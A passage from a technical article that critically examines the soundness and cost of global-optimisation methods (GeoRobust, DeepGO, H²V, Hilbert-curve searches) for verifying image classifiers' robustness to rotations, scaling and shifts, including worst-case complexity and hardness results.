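S is the steepest slope GeoRobust has observed between any box's centre and the new points around it. The numbers s₁ to sₙ are the side lengths of the one box whose centre has the lowest margin. Half their sum is the distance from that centre to a corner, measured by adding the distances in each coordinate. GeoRobust counts an image as verified if this lower value is positive.

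The lower value can be wrong because S comes from samples. DeepGO reduces this risk by multiplying its steepest slope by a factor above 1, but GeoRobust does not. For w with the dip at 0.3, the first three evaluations, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, give 1.07, 0.4 and 0.43. The steepest slope is 2 and the middle interval has width 1/3, so the lower value is 0.4 − 2 · (1/3)/2 = 0.07. Under GeoRobust's rule, the function would count as verified, although its minimum is −0.2.

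The lower value can also be wrong when S is large enough, because the formula uses only one box. Suppose S = 2 is a valid constant, the best interval has central value 0.3 and half-width 0.01, and a wider interval elsewhere has central value 0.5 and half-width 0.3. The formula gives 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.28, but the margin could fall to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 in the wider interval. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound requires the best box to contain the global minimum, but GeoRobust cannot check this. A certificate would need the lowest bound over all the boxes, calculated with a proved constant.

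For rotation alone or scaling alone on small images, GeoRobust verified the same share of images as a 2,000-point grid search in all five settings, using 244 evaluations per image on average. With only one parameter, a grid that fine is unlikely to be wrong, so the match is good evidence that the lower values were usually right for these networks.

Wang and colleagues also report that GeoRobust outperforms earlier verifiers. For example, for rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, it verified 66.4% of images, while TSS certified 63.6%. TSS adds random noise to the input and derives a certificate that holds with high probability. GeoRobust's percentage comes with no such guarantee, so the comparison doesn't show that GeoRobust certifies more images.

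The test with all four parameters used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, with rotations of up to 20 degrees, scale changes of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels. GeoRobust and a grid of 100,000 points both gave 46%, but GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per image and the grid took 251. GeoRobust used 1,295 evaluations on average, about as many as a grid with six values per parameter (6⁴ = 1,296), which would test a rotation angle roughly every seven degrees. GeoRobust concentrates its evaluations where the margin is low, which makes it good at finding counterexamples but leaves large boxes elsewhere.

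Wang and colleagues then ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers with the same ranges, allowing at most 150 iterations and 3,000 evaluations per image. The average time per image ranged from 3 to 11 seconds. The table gives seven of the results. BEiT, ViT and Swin are transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Correct on original images | Correct under attack | Positive lower value |
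|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Large ViT | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |

The drop in accuracy from the original images to the attacked ones is the most certain result here, because every failure is an actual misclassified image. ResNet34 classified only 10.6% of images correctly under geometric changes that would not confuse a person. The difference between the last two columns, 21.4% for Swin, is the share of images that were still classified correctly after the attack but did not get a positive lower value.

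Wang and colleagues conclude that classifiers with more parameters are more robust, but the evidence for a general trend is weak. The linear correlation between the parameter count and the last column is about 0.36 across all 18 classifiers, and about −0.08 without the two largest, Large ViT and Large BEiT. They also conclude that extra depth helps more than extra width. ResNet101 did better than a widened ResNet50, at 48.2% compared with 40.0%, but the even deeper ResNet152 did slightly worse than ResNet101.

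### What the "provable guarantees" cover

The papers on DeepGO, DeepAgn and GeoRobust all claim provable guarantees. The table shows separately whether each method converges to the true minimum and whether its lower value is valid when the search stops.

| Method | Condition for finding the minimum in the limit | Condition for a valid lower value at a finite step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGO and DeepAgn | K is valid at every level | K is valid at every level, and the search allows for the inner errors |
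| DIRECT | The function is continuous | It gives no lower value |
| GeoRobust | The function is continuous, and the search has no depth limit | The best box contains a minimiser, and the margin falls no faster than S on the way there from the centre |

With DeepGO, the user can prove K from the weights, which makes the lower value a certified lower bound. DeepAgn's main advantage is that it doesn't need the weights, but without them its users normally have only an estimate of K.

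The abstract by Wang and colleagues promises "provable guarantees on finding the worst-case combination", and their theorem concerns the lowest value found. It states that after T iterations with n parameters, this value exceeds the true minimum by less than

K̃ · (T + 1)^(−1/n),

where K̃ is the true Lipschitz constant after rescaling every parameter range to length 1. With four parameters and 150 iterations, the limit is about 0.29K̃. If K̃ is 10, the true minimum could be almost 2.9 below the lowest margin found. Since GeoRobust never calculates a valid K̃, the theorem describes how the error shrinks but does not give the user a number to subtract.

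The program also stops before reaching the limit that the convergence proof needs. In the ImageNet tests it cut no side more than six times, so the smallest boxes were 1/729 of each range wide, or about 0.05 degrees for rotation. The search can miss a dip that fits between the centres of such boxes, however long it runs. In their comparison of methods, Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit GeoRobust with a guaranteed lower bound and list "None" under its requirements. Without conditions, each of these tools gives only an upper bound, which is the lowest margin it has found.

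## Turning many dimensions into one with a space-filling curve

Nesting multiplies the number of evaluations with every added input dimension, and dividing the input set into boxes loses the tight bound that two neighbouring trial points provide in one dimension. A third approach searches along a continuous curve that passes through every point in the box, so that a single number between 0 and 1 can specify any input. H²V, a recent tool for geometric perturbations, works this way. However, a Lipschitz margin function is only Hölder continuous along the curve, so each evaluation gives a weaker bound.

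### Building the Hilbert curve

Peano described the first space-filling curve in 1890, and Hilbert published his version a year later. In two dimensions, Hilbert's construction goes as follows:

1. Cut the unit square into quarters and the interval from 0 to 1 into four equal pieces. Assign the pieces, in order, to the lower-left, upper-left, upper-right and lower-right quarters.
2. Cut every quarter and every piece into four again. In the two upper quarters, visit the small squares in the same order as before. In the lower-left quarter, flip that pattern across the rising diagonal, and in the lower-right quarter, flip it across the falling one. The last small square of each quarter then shares an edge with the first small square of the next.
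3. Apply the same rule inside every small square, flipping it along with the pattern it belongs to, and continue without end.

After two levels, the curve visits the 16 small squares in this order:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 6 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Second row | 5 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Third row | 4 | 3 | 14 | 13 |
| Bottom row | 1 | 2 | 15 | 16 |

Joining the centres in this order gives the level-2 approximation. A point that lies in a given small square at one level stays in that square at all later levels, a property that *Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification* (2024) relies on when it uses the curve to imitate probability distributions. So from level k onwards, no point moves farther than the diagonal of a level-k square, √2/2ᵏ. The approximations converge to a continuous curve, which passes through every point of the square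 because it visits every small square at every level.

In N dimensions, each level cuts every cube into 2^N smaller ones. At level k, there are 2^(Nk) sub-cubes with sides of length 2^(−k), and each corresponds to a subinterval of length 2^(−Nk). Consecutive sub-cubes share a face.

### Close on the line and close in the cube

Two nearby numbers on the interval lie in the same piece or in consecutive pieces, so the curve sends them to points in the same small square or in two small squares that touch. Those points are therefore also close together.

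The reverse does not hold, because points close together in the square can be far apart along the curve. Squares 2 and 15 in the table share an edge, but the curve visits 12 other squares between them. Finer levels don't help, because the finished curve passes through the middle of the bottom edge twice, at 1/12 and at 11/12. To see why, let t be the position at which the curve reaches the top-left corner of the square. That corner is also the top-left corner of the second quarter, where the pattern has its original orientation, so t = 1/4 + t/4, which gives t = 1/3. In the first quarter, the pattern is flipped, so the corresponding corner is at the middle of the whole square's bottom edge. The curve reaches it a third of the way through the first quarter of the interval, at 1/12. The left and right halves of the curve are mirror images, so the curve reaches the same point again at 11/12.

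Any continuous curve that fills a square must visit some points more than once. If it visited every point exactly once, the interval and the square would have the same topology. They don't, because removing an interior point splits the interval in two, while removing any one point leaves the square connected.

Lera and Sergeyev (2015), in *Deterministic global optimization using space-filling curves and multiple estimates*, note that a point in N dimensions can have up to 2^N addresses on the curve, which may be far apart. With four geometric parameters, a single image transformation can therefore have up to 16 addresses. A lower bound must cover all of them, although a search for the minimiser needs to find only one. For example, 1/12 and 11/12 stand for the same input, but an evaluation at 1/12 does not raise the bound around 11/12.

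The curve works well for finding minima. Lera and Sergeyev ran a version of DIRECT along the curve on 800 test functions with two to five inputs, and it found the minimum of every one within a million evaluations. The original DIRECT failed on 31. The runs stopped once a trial point was close enough to the known minimiser, so they did not test whether the method could prove a lower bound.

### The exponent 1/N and the constant

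Let p(x) be the point that the curve assigns to the number x. For two different numbers x and x′, let k be the level for which 2^(−N(k+1)) < |x − x′| ≤ 2^(−Nk).

- Since |x − x′| is at most the length of a level-k piece, p(x) and p(x′) lie in the same sub-cube or in two that share a face. Two such sub-cubes form a box with one side of length 2·2^(−k) and N − 1 sides of length 2^(−k). Its diagonal is 2^(−k)·√(4 + N − 1), or 2^(−k)·√(N + 3), so the two points are no farther apart than that.
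- Since |x − x′| is greater than 2^(−N(k+1)), its Nth root is greater than half of 2^(−k). Therefore 2^(−k) is less than 2·|x − x′|^(1/N).

Together these give

‖p(x) − p(x′)‖ ≤ 2√(N + 3) · |x − x′|^(1/N).

If the margin function h has Lipschitz constant L on the cube, then f(x) = h(p(x)), its value along the curve, changes by at most L times this distance. So f is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/N and constant

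H = 2L√(N + 3).

Lera and Sergeyev give the same constant, as does *Index Information Algorithm with Local Tuning for Solving Multidimensional Global Optimization Problems* (Sergeyev, Pugliese and Famularo, 2011). The constant is about 4.47L for two inputs and 5.29L for four. L must be a Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance on a cube with sides of length 1, so the user has to rescale the parameters first. For example, if the margin changes by at most 0.1 per degree and the rotation range is 40 degrees, the margin changes by at most 4 per unit after rescaling.

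The constant is not the smallest possible. When N = 1, the curve is the interval itself, and the formula gives 4L, although L is enough. But the exponent 1/N cannot be made larger. Suppose a curve had an exponent a greater than 1/N. If we cut the interval into n equal pieces, each piece would trace out a set with a diameter of at most a constant times n^(−a), and therefore a volume of at most a constant times n^(−aN). The total volume would be at most a constant times n^(1−aN), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the curve could not fill the cube.

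### The lower bound between two trial points

Suppose the search has evaluated f at the ends of an interval from a to b. For every x between them, the Hölder condition gives two lower bounds:

f(a) − H(x − a)^(1/N) and f(b) − H(b − x)^(1/N).

On a graph, these are two cusps instead of the sawtooth's two straight lines. Each drops vertically at its trial point and flattens out farther away. The first falls from left to right and the second rises, so with a valid H they cross once. The higher of the two curves is lowest at this crossing, and its height there is the lower bound for the interval.

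Let u and v be the Nth roots of the distances from the crossing to a and to b. Setting the two curves equal gives u − v = (f(a) − f(b))/H, and the two distances add up to the interval's length, so uᴺ + vᴺ = b − a. Averaging the two equal heights gives the bound:

(f(a) + f(b))/2 − H(u + v)/2.

With N = 1, u + v is the length of the interval and the formula is the sawtooth's. With N = 2, let D = (f(a) − f(b))/H. Then (u + v)² = 2(b − a) − D², so the bound is

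(f(a) + f(b))/2 − (H/2)·√(2(b − a) − D²).

For example, take an interval from 0 to 0.1 with end values 1.0 and 0.6, and let H = 2. Then D = 0.2, the square root is 0.4, and the bound is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The two cusps cross at 0.09, where the first has fallen by 2·√0.09 = 0.6 and the second by 2·√0.01 = 0.2.

For N = 4, the equation for u + v becomes a quadratic in (u + v)², and for larger N a program can approximate the crossing by repeated halving. The lower of the two curves at the approximate point is still a valid bound, because the curve from b is below the crossing's height to the left of the crossing and the curve from a is below it to the right. A quicker option is to replace (u + v)/2 by ((b − a)/2)^(1/N), which is never smaller. In the example, this lowers the bound from 0.4 to about 0.35.

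Some algorithms avoid the crossing altogether. Lera and Sergeyev evaluate each interval at its centre and use the value there minus H times the half-width to the power 1/N. Sergeyev and colleagues keep the trial points at the ends but don't look for the lowest crossing. They rank the intervals by a score that they interpret, after normalisation, as the probability of containing the minimiser. In the best-ranked interval, they place the next trial at the midpoint, shifted towards the lower end value by

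|f(a) − f(b)|ᴺ / (2rMᴺ),

where M is an estimated Hölder constant and r is the reliability parameter. With N = 1 this is the tip of a sawtooth with constant rM. With more inputs it differs from the crossing, and in the example it gives about 0.07 instead of 0.09 if M is 2 and r is just above 1. This does no harm, because a bound is valid wherever the trial points are, provided H is valid.

*Efficient global optimization of multivariate functions* combines the Hölder curves with information from secants, the straight lines through pairs of points on the graph. In several dimensions it uses an α-dense curve, which only has to pass within a distance α of every point in the box. Subtracting Lα from a lower bound along the curve gives a lower bound for the whole box.

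### How much weaker the bound becomes

The function g(x, y) = w(x) + 2|y − x| from the nested search shows how loose the curve can make the lower bound. Its steepest slope on the unit square is √(4² + 2²) = 2√5, so H = 2 · 2√5 · √5 = 20. The curve starts at the lower-left corner, where g is 1.4, and ends at the lower-right corner, where g is 2.6. The cusps from these two values cross at about −12.1, while the true minimum is 0.2.

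Part of the loss comes from ignoring that each level-k piece of the curve exactly fills a sub-cube. For both N = 2 and N = 4, evaluating the function at the middle of the piece and using H subtracts about 4.5 times as much as evaluating it at the centre of the sub-cube and using L. When L is known, it is therefore better to treat the pieces as boxes and use the curve only to order them.

### The error from a finite curve

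A program cannot follow the finished curve, so it uses the approximation at some level M. This approximation misses most of the cube, so a lower bound computed along it holds only on the approximation itself. The margin function may be lower between two strands.

The correction is simple. Every point of the cube lies in a sub-cube with sides of length 2^(−M), and the curve passes through the centre of that sub-cube. The farthest a point can be from the centre is half the diagonal, √N·2^(−(M+1)). If U is a lower bound along the curve, then

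U − 2^(−(M+1))·L√N

is a lower bound on the whole cube, as a theorem that Lera and Sergeyev quote states. For g at level 10, we have to subtract about 0.003. For a function of four parameters with L = 100, the correction at the same level is about 0.098, so a bound of 0.09 along the curve does not prove that the margin is positive.

More levels reduce the correction, but each level needs N binary digits of the number x. Lera and Sergeyev therefore require NM to be less than 52, the number of binary digits in the fractional part of a standard floating-point number. Four parameters allow 12 levels and a correction of L/4096, while eight free pixels allow only six levels and a correction of about 0.022L. With 52 or more inputs, no level fits. Extended-precision arithmetic would raise this limit, but the approach suits a few geometric parameters better than whole images.

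### H²V

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) uses a Hilbert construction to reduce the search over several geometric parameters to a search over one. Its tool, H²V, then applies Hölder optimisation, repeatedly refining an estimate of the Hölder constant and using it to construct the lower bound.

If the constant is estimated, the lower bound is only an estimate too, and on a curve the error can be large. The values of g at the two ends of the curve differ by 1.2, and the ends are a distance of 1 apart, so the steepest sampled slope is 1.2. Multiplying it by a reliability factor of 1.2, as in the earlier slope-rule example, gives H = 1.44, and the cusps then cross at a height of about 1.18. After two evaluations, a search with this rule would therefore give a lower bound above 1, although the minimum of g is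 0.2. H²V may well use a more careful rule, but no rule based only on evaluations can exclude such errors. Sergeyev and colleagues credit Stephens and Baritompa with a general theorem to this effect, which also covers random algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues call the task "validation" and acknowledge that Hölder optimisation might converge to a local minimum and so give an incorrect robustness result. They also identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, and add heuristics to the global search to reduce the risk when those conditions don't hold.

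The theorem implies that any condition guaranteeing a sound verdict after finitely many steps must use some fact about the network besides the sampled values, such as a proved Lipschitz constant. Sergeyev and colleagues extend the earlier convergence condition for estimated constants to searches along a curve, but the user still cannot tell whether r is large enough to satisfy it.

Their theory suggests an r above about 2.83 for two inputs, and their experiments show what happens when r is slightly smaller. They constructed 20 two-input problems in which the task was to minimize a function over a narrow ring. With r = 2.5, their algorithm found the minimum in 18 of the problems, and with r = 3 it found all 20 but needed nearly twice as many evaluations of the function. They could identify the two failures only because they had already found the minima using a fine grid.

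### The evidence from tests

Zhang and colleagues found no incorrect results among those that H²V validated on a large set of problems from SoundnessBench and the verification competition VNN-COMP. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples, so an error-free run on it is better evidence of soundness than one on ordinary networks, where a wrong "safe" verdict might go unnoticed.

If a method errs with probability p on each of n independent tests, it makes no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After zero errors in n representative tests, we can therefore conclude only that the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000.

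To estimate how often H²V wrongly certifies an unsafe input set, n should include only the unsafe problems on which it reached a verdict, which is usually fewer than the benchmark contains. A "safe" verdict can be wrong only if a counterexample exists, and a run that ends in a timeout or "unknown" gives no verdict to check. Correct verdicts on all 260 of SoundnessBench's planted counterexamples would put an upper limit of about 1.2% on this error rate. But those counterexamples come from only 26 networks. If H²V tends to succeed or fail on all the counterexamples in a network together, the effective n is closer to 26 and the limit is closer to 11%.

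The tests must also resemble the intended use. SoundnessBench's networks are small and specially trained, whereas a user of H²V might want to bound a ResNet152's output on rotated and shifted photographs. The error rate there could be lower, since networks trained in the ordinary way probably have fewer hidden narrow dips, but the benchmark doesn't measure it. A certified lower bound must also hold for one particular photograph and network, which a low error rate over many problems can't prove.

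In their larger experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran H²V on ImageNet classifiers from ResNet34 to ResNet152 and on vision transformers, and they describe its scalability as state of the art. They also report being the first to validate the robustness of large 3D video networks to geometric perturbations. These networks process many frames together, and the tests used long frame sequences from Kinetics and UCF101, two datasets of human action clips.

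These claims of scale are plausible because H²V searches over the parameters of the perturbation, not pixels. A clip of 64 frames at 224 by 224 pixels has more than three million pixels, but rotating all the frames by the same angle takes only one parameter. As with DeepGO, a larger network mainly makes each evaluation slower. However, nobody knows the true minimum margin for networks of this size, so these runs show that H²V can finish but reveal little about whether its verdicts are correct.

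### Which methods share the risk

Zhang and colleagues say that H²V risks settling on a local minimum "in common with current methods". The other tools that infer steepness from samples do share this risk. DeepGO and DeepAgn face it when they estimate their constants. GeoRobust, which Wang and colleagues describe as a black-box analyser, faces it too, and also computes its lower value from a single box.

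This risk does not apply to current methods in general. DeepGO avoids it if it uses a proved constant and allows for the errors of the inner searches. DeepG, an older tool that bounds how each pixel changes under a geometric perturbation, avoids it too. According to Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, DeepG also searches for a minimum by splitting intervals, but it uses a valid Lipschitz constant, so its bounds hold at every step. Their Super-DeepG keeps the valid constant and replaces the search with a single pass over equal intervals. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also builds on DeepG. Durand and colleagues extend Lipschitz optimisation to changes of camera position.

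Bound propagation doesn't search for a minimum, so it can't get stuck in a local one. Cohen and colleagues require deterministic and sound guarantees, so they exclude "unsound methods" and randomised smoothing from their comparison.

Someone who has the network's weights can remove the risk from a search along a Hilbert curve by proving a Lipschitz constant L, setting H = 2L√(N + 3) and subtracting the correction for the finite level. However, each evaluation then covers very little of the line. With four parameters and L = 10, H is about 53, and a margin of 1 at a trial point guarantees a positive margin for only (1/53)⁴, or about 0.00000013, on either side of that point on the line.

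## What a tight bound costs

A search with a valid constant always closes the gap eventually, but it may need more evaluations than any computer can perform. The evaluations are easiest to count for a uniform grid, which also gives the best guarantee possible for any method that uses only function values.

### Counting evaluations

Take a cube with n inputs and sides of length 1, measure distance in the maximum norm, and let L be a valid constant. Cutting every side into p equal parts gives pⁿ small cubes, and no point is farther than 1/(2p) from the centre of its small cube. If we evaluate the function at every centre, the lower bound is L/(2p) below the lowest value found. To reduce this gap to a tolerance e, p must be at least L/(2e), so the grid takes about

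(L/2e)ⁿ evaluations.

Suppose the margin is about 1 throughout the cube and L is 20. A certificate then requires a tolerance of about 1, so L/e is 20 and the cube needs ten points along each side.

| Inputs | Evaluations | Time at 1,000 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 100 million | 28 hours |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 32 years |

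The assumed speed is too high for a large image classifier. In the ResNet50 test of GeoRobust, evaluating a grid of 100,000 points took 251 seconds, or about 400 evaluations a second. Even a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only three more input variables in the same time.

A search is therefore feasible over a rotation, a scale factor and two shifts, but not over thousands of free pixels. A handwritten digit in the usual format has 784 pixels, and splitting each pixel's range in half once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 237 digits. A grid can certify a box of that many pixels only if the box is so small that one evaluation at the centre is enough.

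The constant L matters almost as much as the number of inputs. If the proved L in the four-input example were 2,000 instead of 20, the grid would need a trillion evaluations instead of 10,000.

Separate limits for each parameter can reduce the number of grid points. Suppose the margin changes by at most 14, 4, 1 and 1 across the ranges of the four parameters. These limits sum to L = 20, but the parameters with larger limits need more points. With 28, 8, 2 and 2 points, each parameter adds 0.25 to the possible fall between grid points, so the total is still 1, but the grid has 896 points instead of 10,000.

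### The worst case

No method can improve on the uniform grid for every function. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves this by imagining an adversary who makes up the function while the method is running:

1. Divide the cube into pⁿ small cubes, as before.
2. Whenever the method evaluates the function, the adversary answers 0.
3. If the method stops after fewer than pⁿ evaluations, at least one small cube has no trial point in its interior.
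4. The adversary now chooses a function that is 0 outside that cube and falls with slope L towards its centre, where it reaches −L/(2p).

This function has a minimum of −L/(2p), agrees with all the answers, and satisfies the constant L. The function that is 0 everywhere also agrees with them, so a sound method must give both functions the same lower bound, which can be no higher than −L/(2p). With four inputs, L = 20 and p = 10, any sound method that stops after 9,999 evaluations has a gap of at least 1 on the zero function. The grid achieves a gap of 1 with 10,000 evaluations.

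The adversary's dip is never steeper than the user's proved constant allows, unlike the spikes that make estimated constants fail, which can be arbitrarily steep. Choosing trial points at random doesn't help much either. If the dip is in a randomly chosen cube out of 10,000 small ones, then 5,000 evaluations miss it with probability at least one half.

The same result appears in *Nonlinear Optimization* (Nesterov, 2018), the first chapter of a textbook, where Nesterov calls it "very pessimistic".

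### The cost of searching along a curve

A search along a space-filling curve has only one variable, but it still evaluates a function on the n-dimensional cube, so the adversary argument applies to it too. With the usual Hölder constant, it does considerably worse than a grid.

To compare them for four inputs, let L now be the constant for Euclidean distance. The corners of a four-dimensional cube with side s are at distance √4·s/2 = s from its centre. A grid therefore needs (L/e)⁴ cubes of side e/L.

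Along the curve, the margin has exponent 1/4 and constant H = 2L√(4 + 3) = 2√7·L. Lera and Sergeyev evaluate an interval of length d at its midpoint and subtract H·(d/2)^(1/4). Setting this equal to e gives d = 2(e/H)⁴, so the number of intervals is

1/d = ½·(H/e)⁴ = ½·(2√7)⁴·(L/e)⁴ = 392·(L/e)⁴.

The curve needs 392 times as many points as the grid. If L/e is 20, the curve needs 62.7 million evaluations and the grid needs 160,000. At 1,000 evaluations a second, that is about 17 hours instead of under three minutes. The same calculation gives a factor of 20 for two inputs and 117,128 for eight. A smaller valid H would reduce these factors, but in the worst case the curve would still need at least as many points as the grid.

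These numbers help explain why so many tools estimate their constants. For n inputs, the number of points in a uniform cover is proportional to the nth power of the constant, so with four inputs, a constant five times smaller needs 625 times fewer evaluations. The 62.7 million evaluations along the curve would fall to about 100,000, but the result would be a proof only if the smaller constant is valid.

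### Functions that are easier than the worst case

A reasonable objection is that nobody trains a network to defeat a verifier, so the worst case may say little about ordinary networks. Bachoc and colleagues calculate the cost for each function separately. If h is the function, m its minimum and n the number of inputs, the number of evaluations needed to find the minimum to within e, and to prove it, is nearly proportional to

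∫ dx / (h(x) − m + e)ⁿ,

where the integral is over the whole input set. Hansen and colleagues had proved the upper bound for one input in 1991, and left the extension to several inputs open.

The integral is largest for a constant function, since h(x) − m is then zero everywhere. With four inputs, reducing e from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the integral by 10,000 for a constant function, but only by about five for a function that rises from its minimum at the cube's centre with slope 10 in the maximum norm.

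For a certificate, e only has to be slightly smaller than m, so the number of evaluations depends roughly on the integral of 1/h(x)ⁿ, where h(x) is the margin at x. With four inputs, a region where the margin is 10 needs about one ten-thousandth as many evaluations as an equally large region where it is 1. Unlike a uniform grid, an adaptive search can exploit this difference.

Bachoc and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of evaluations for every function, not just the worst one. It applies to any method that knows only L and the function's values, and it is lower than their upper bound by a factor that includes log(1/e). The lower bound weakens as L approaches the function's true constant, but users rarely have such a tight constant for a large network.

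The objection holds for many functions of a few inputs, but not for searches over pixels. An evaluation that returns a margin of h rules out counterexamples only within a distance of h/L. If the largest margin anywhere in the cube is M, each evaluation covers at most a fraction (2M/L)ⁿ of the volume, so a certificate needs at least (L/2M)ⁿ evaluations. With 784 pixels and L = 4M, the minimum is again 2⁷⁸⁴, whatever the function's shape.

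### What knowing the weights changes

The adversary's argument also assumes that the method uses only function values. A user with the weights knows the whole function, and can bound the output over infinitely many inputs with one pass of interval arithmetic. But even with the weights, exact verification is not easy for every network.

Computer scientists usually express such limits through NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs checkable in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Katz and colleagues, among others, have proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-hard.

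A straightforward exact method for networks with few inputs is to list every region on which the network is linear and find the minimum on each. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most about 4.1 million regions with four inputs, and 203 billion with eight. Unlike the number of grid points, the number of regions doesn't depend on L or e, but the number of inputs is still in the exponent.

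Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, ask whether a better algorithm could avoid this. They prove that deciding whether a ReLU network ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d, even with one hidden layer. Computer scientists believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, so there is probably no algorithm whose running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size.

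Their result also shows that listing the regions is essentially optimal for networks of fixed depth, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This standard conjecture states that the 3-SAT problem requires exponential time. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. If the conjecture is true, the exponent in the running time of exact verification must grow in proportion to d.

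These are worst-case results too. They allow a verifier to be fast on many trained networks, but not on all networks.

### The cost of an exact constant

Computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is also hard. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that this is NP-hard in the Euclidean norm for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended the result to the maximum norm and many other norms, and proved that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

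A certificate needs only a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is much easier to compute than the exact value. For networks with one hidden layer, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, use a semidefinite program to compute an upper bound in polynomial time. They compare it with the "formal" constant, which treats every on/off pattern of the neurons as possible. The bound is at most 1.783 times this constant for the maximum norm, and at most √(π/2), about 1.25, times for Euclidean distance. With four inputs, the Euclidean factor multiplies the number of points in a grid by at most about 2.5.

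However, the formal constant can itself be too large, as it is for the earlier example v.

The 2026 result for input-convex networks covers an especially simple case:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + ReLU(a₂·x) + … + ReLU(aₖ·x).

*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and output weights all equal to 1, deciding whether the global Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at least a given rational number is NP-complete. The problem is also W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs. Both results hold on the unit ball, with whole-number weights and at most nine non-zero weights per neuron.

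Approximation to any fixed accuracy is fixed-parameter tractable. But unless W[1]-hard problems are easier than researchers believe, no deterministic algorithm can achieve every relative accuracy ε in time f(d) times a polynomial in 1/ε and the network's size, for any function f.

The result depends on the norm. For the maximum norm, the exact constant of this network is its largest output over the input vectors whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, so with four inputs, 16 evaluations are enough. Froese and colleagues prove more generally that computing the maximum-norm constant of an input-convex network is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs. If we measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in each coordinate, computing the constant takes only polynomial time.

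The result does not make convex networks hard to minimise, since standard convex optimisation finds the minimum without a Lipschitz constant. This helps less with classifiers, because a margin is the difference between two scores, and the difference between two convex functions is generally not convex.

### DeepGO's proof of NP-completeness

Ruan and colleagues claim that the problem DeepGO solves is NP-complete. They give a reduction from 3-SAT to prove that it is NP-hard, and an algorithm to prove that it is in NP. The reduction needs a small correction, and the algorithm needs a different argument.

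The reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and −1 for false. For each variable v, the first hidden layer computes ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). For each clause, the second hidden layer adds the three matching values, so "a or b or not c" becomes ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−c). The final function w is minus the smallest clause value, so w is never positive.

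Ruan and colleagues incorrectly state that the formula is satisfiable exactly when w cannot reach 0. For any formula, w is 0 when every input is 0. They show that w is negative at a satisfying assignment and wrongly conclude that it is negative everywhere.

The formula is satisfiable exactly when the minimum of w is below zero. If an assignment satisfies every clause, each clause value is at least 1, so w is −1 or lower at that assignment. Conversely, if w is negative at some input, every clause contains a positive term. Setting the variables with positive inputs to true and the others to false then satisfies the formula.

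With this change, the minimum over the cube where every input lies between −1 and 1 is either 0 or at most −1. Any method that always reduces the gap below 1 could therefore solve 3-SAT, so approximating the minimum this closely is NP-hard, as is computing it exactly. The maximum-norm constant of w is at most 3 for formulas of any length, so a network can be hard to verify even if its constant is small.

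To show that the problem is in NP, Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs have to change and in what order, then apply the one-dimensional search to each, from the last to the first. They conclude that the procedure takes polynomial time because each one-dimensional search does. This doesn't follow if the searches are nested, as they are in DeepGO. With t trials per level and k inputs, nested searches take tᵏ evaluations, even after the order has been guessed.

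Searching each input once while holding the others fixed would avoid the multiplication, but it can miss the minimum. An example is the earlier function g(x, y) = w(x) + 2|y − x|, where w is now the one-input example with its minimum of 0.2 at 0.6. At x = y = 0.9, g is 0.5, and changing either input alone only increases it. A search that starts there stays at 0.5 whichever input it searches first, although the minimum of g is 0.2.

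A better argument is to guess the input itself. For a ReLU network with rational weights, the yes-or-no question is whether the network's minimum over a box is below a given number. The network reaches that minimum at a corner of one of the regions where it is linear, and the corner can be described in polynomial length. Evaluating the network at the corner checks the guess in polynomial time. Sigmoid and softmax networks, which DeepGO also accepts, need an extra argument about numerical precision.

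Ruan and colleagues also present it as an advantage that DeepGO's complexity depends on the number of inputs that change, rather than on the number of hidden neurons. That is true of the evaluation count if L/e stays the same, but L can grow very quickly with depth. For example, the layer

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

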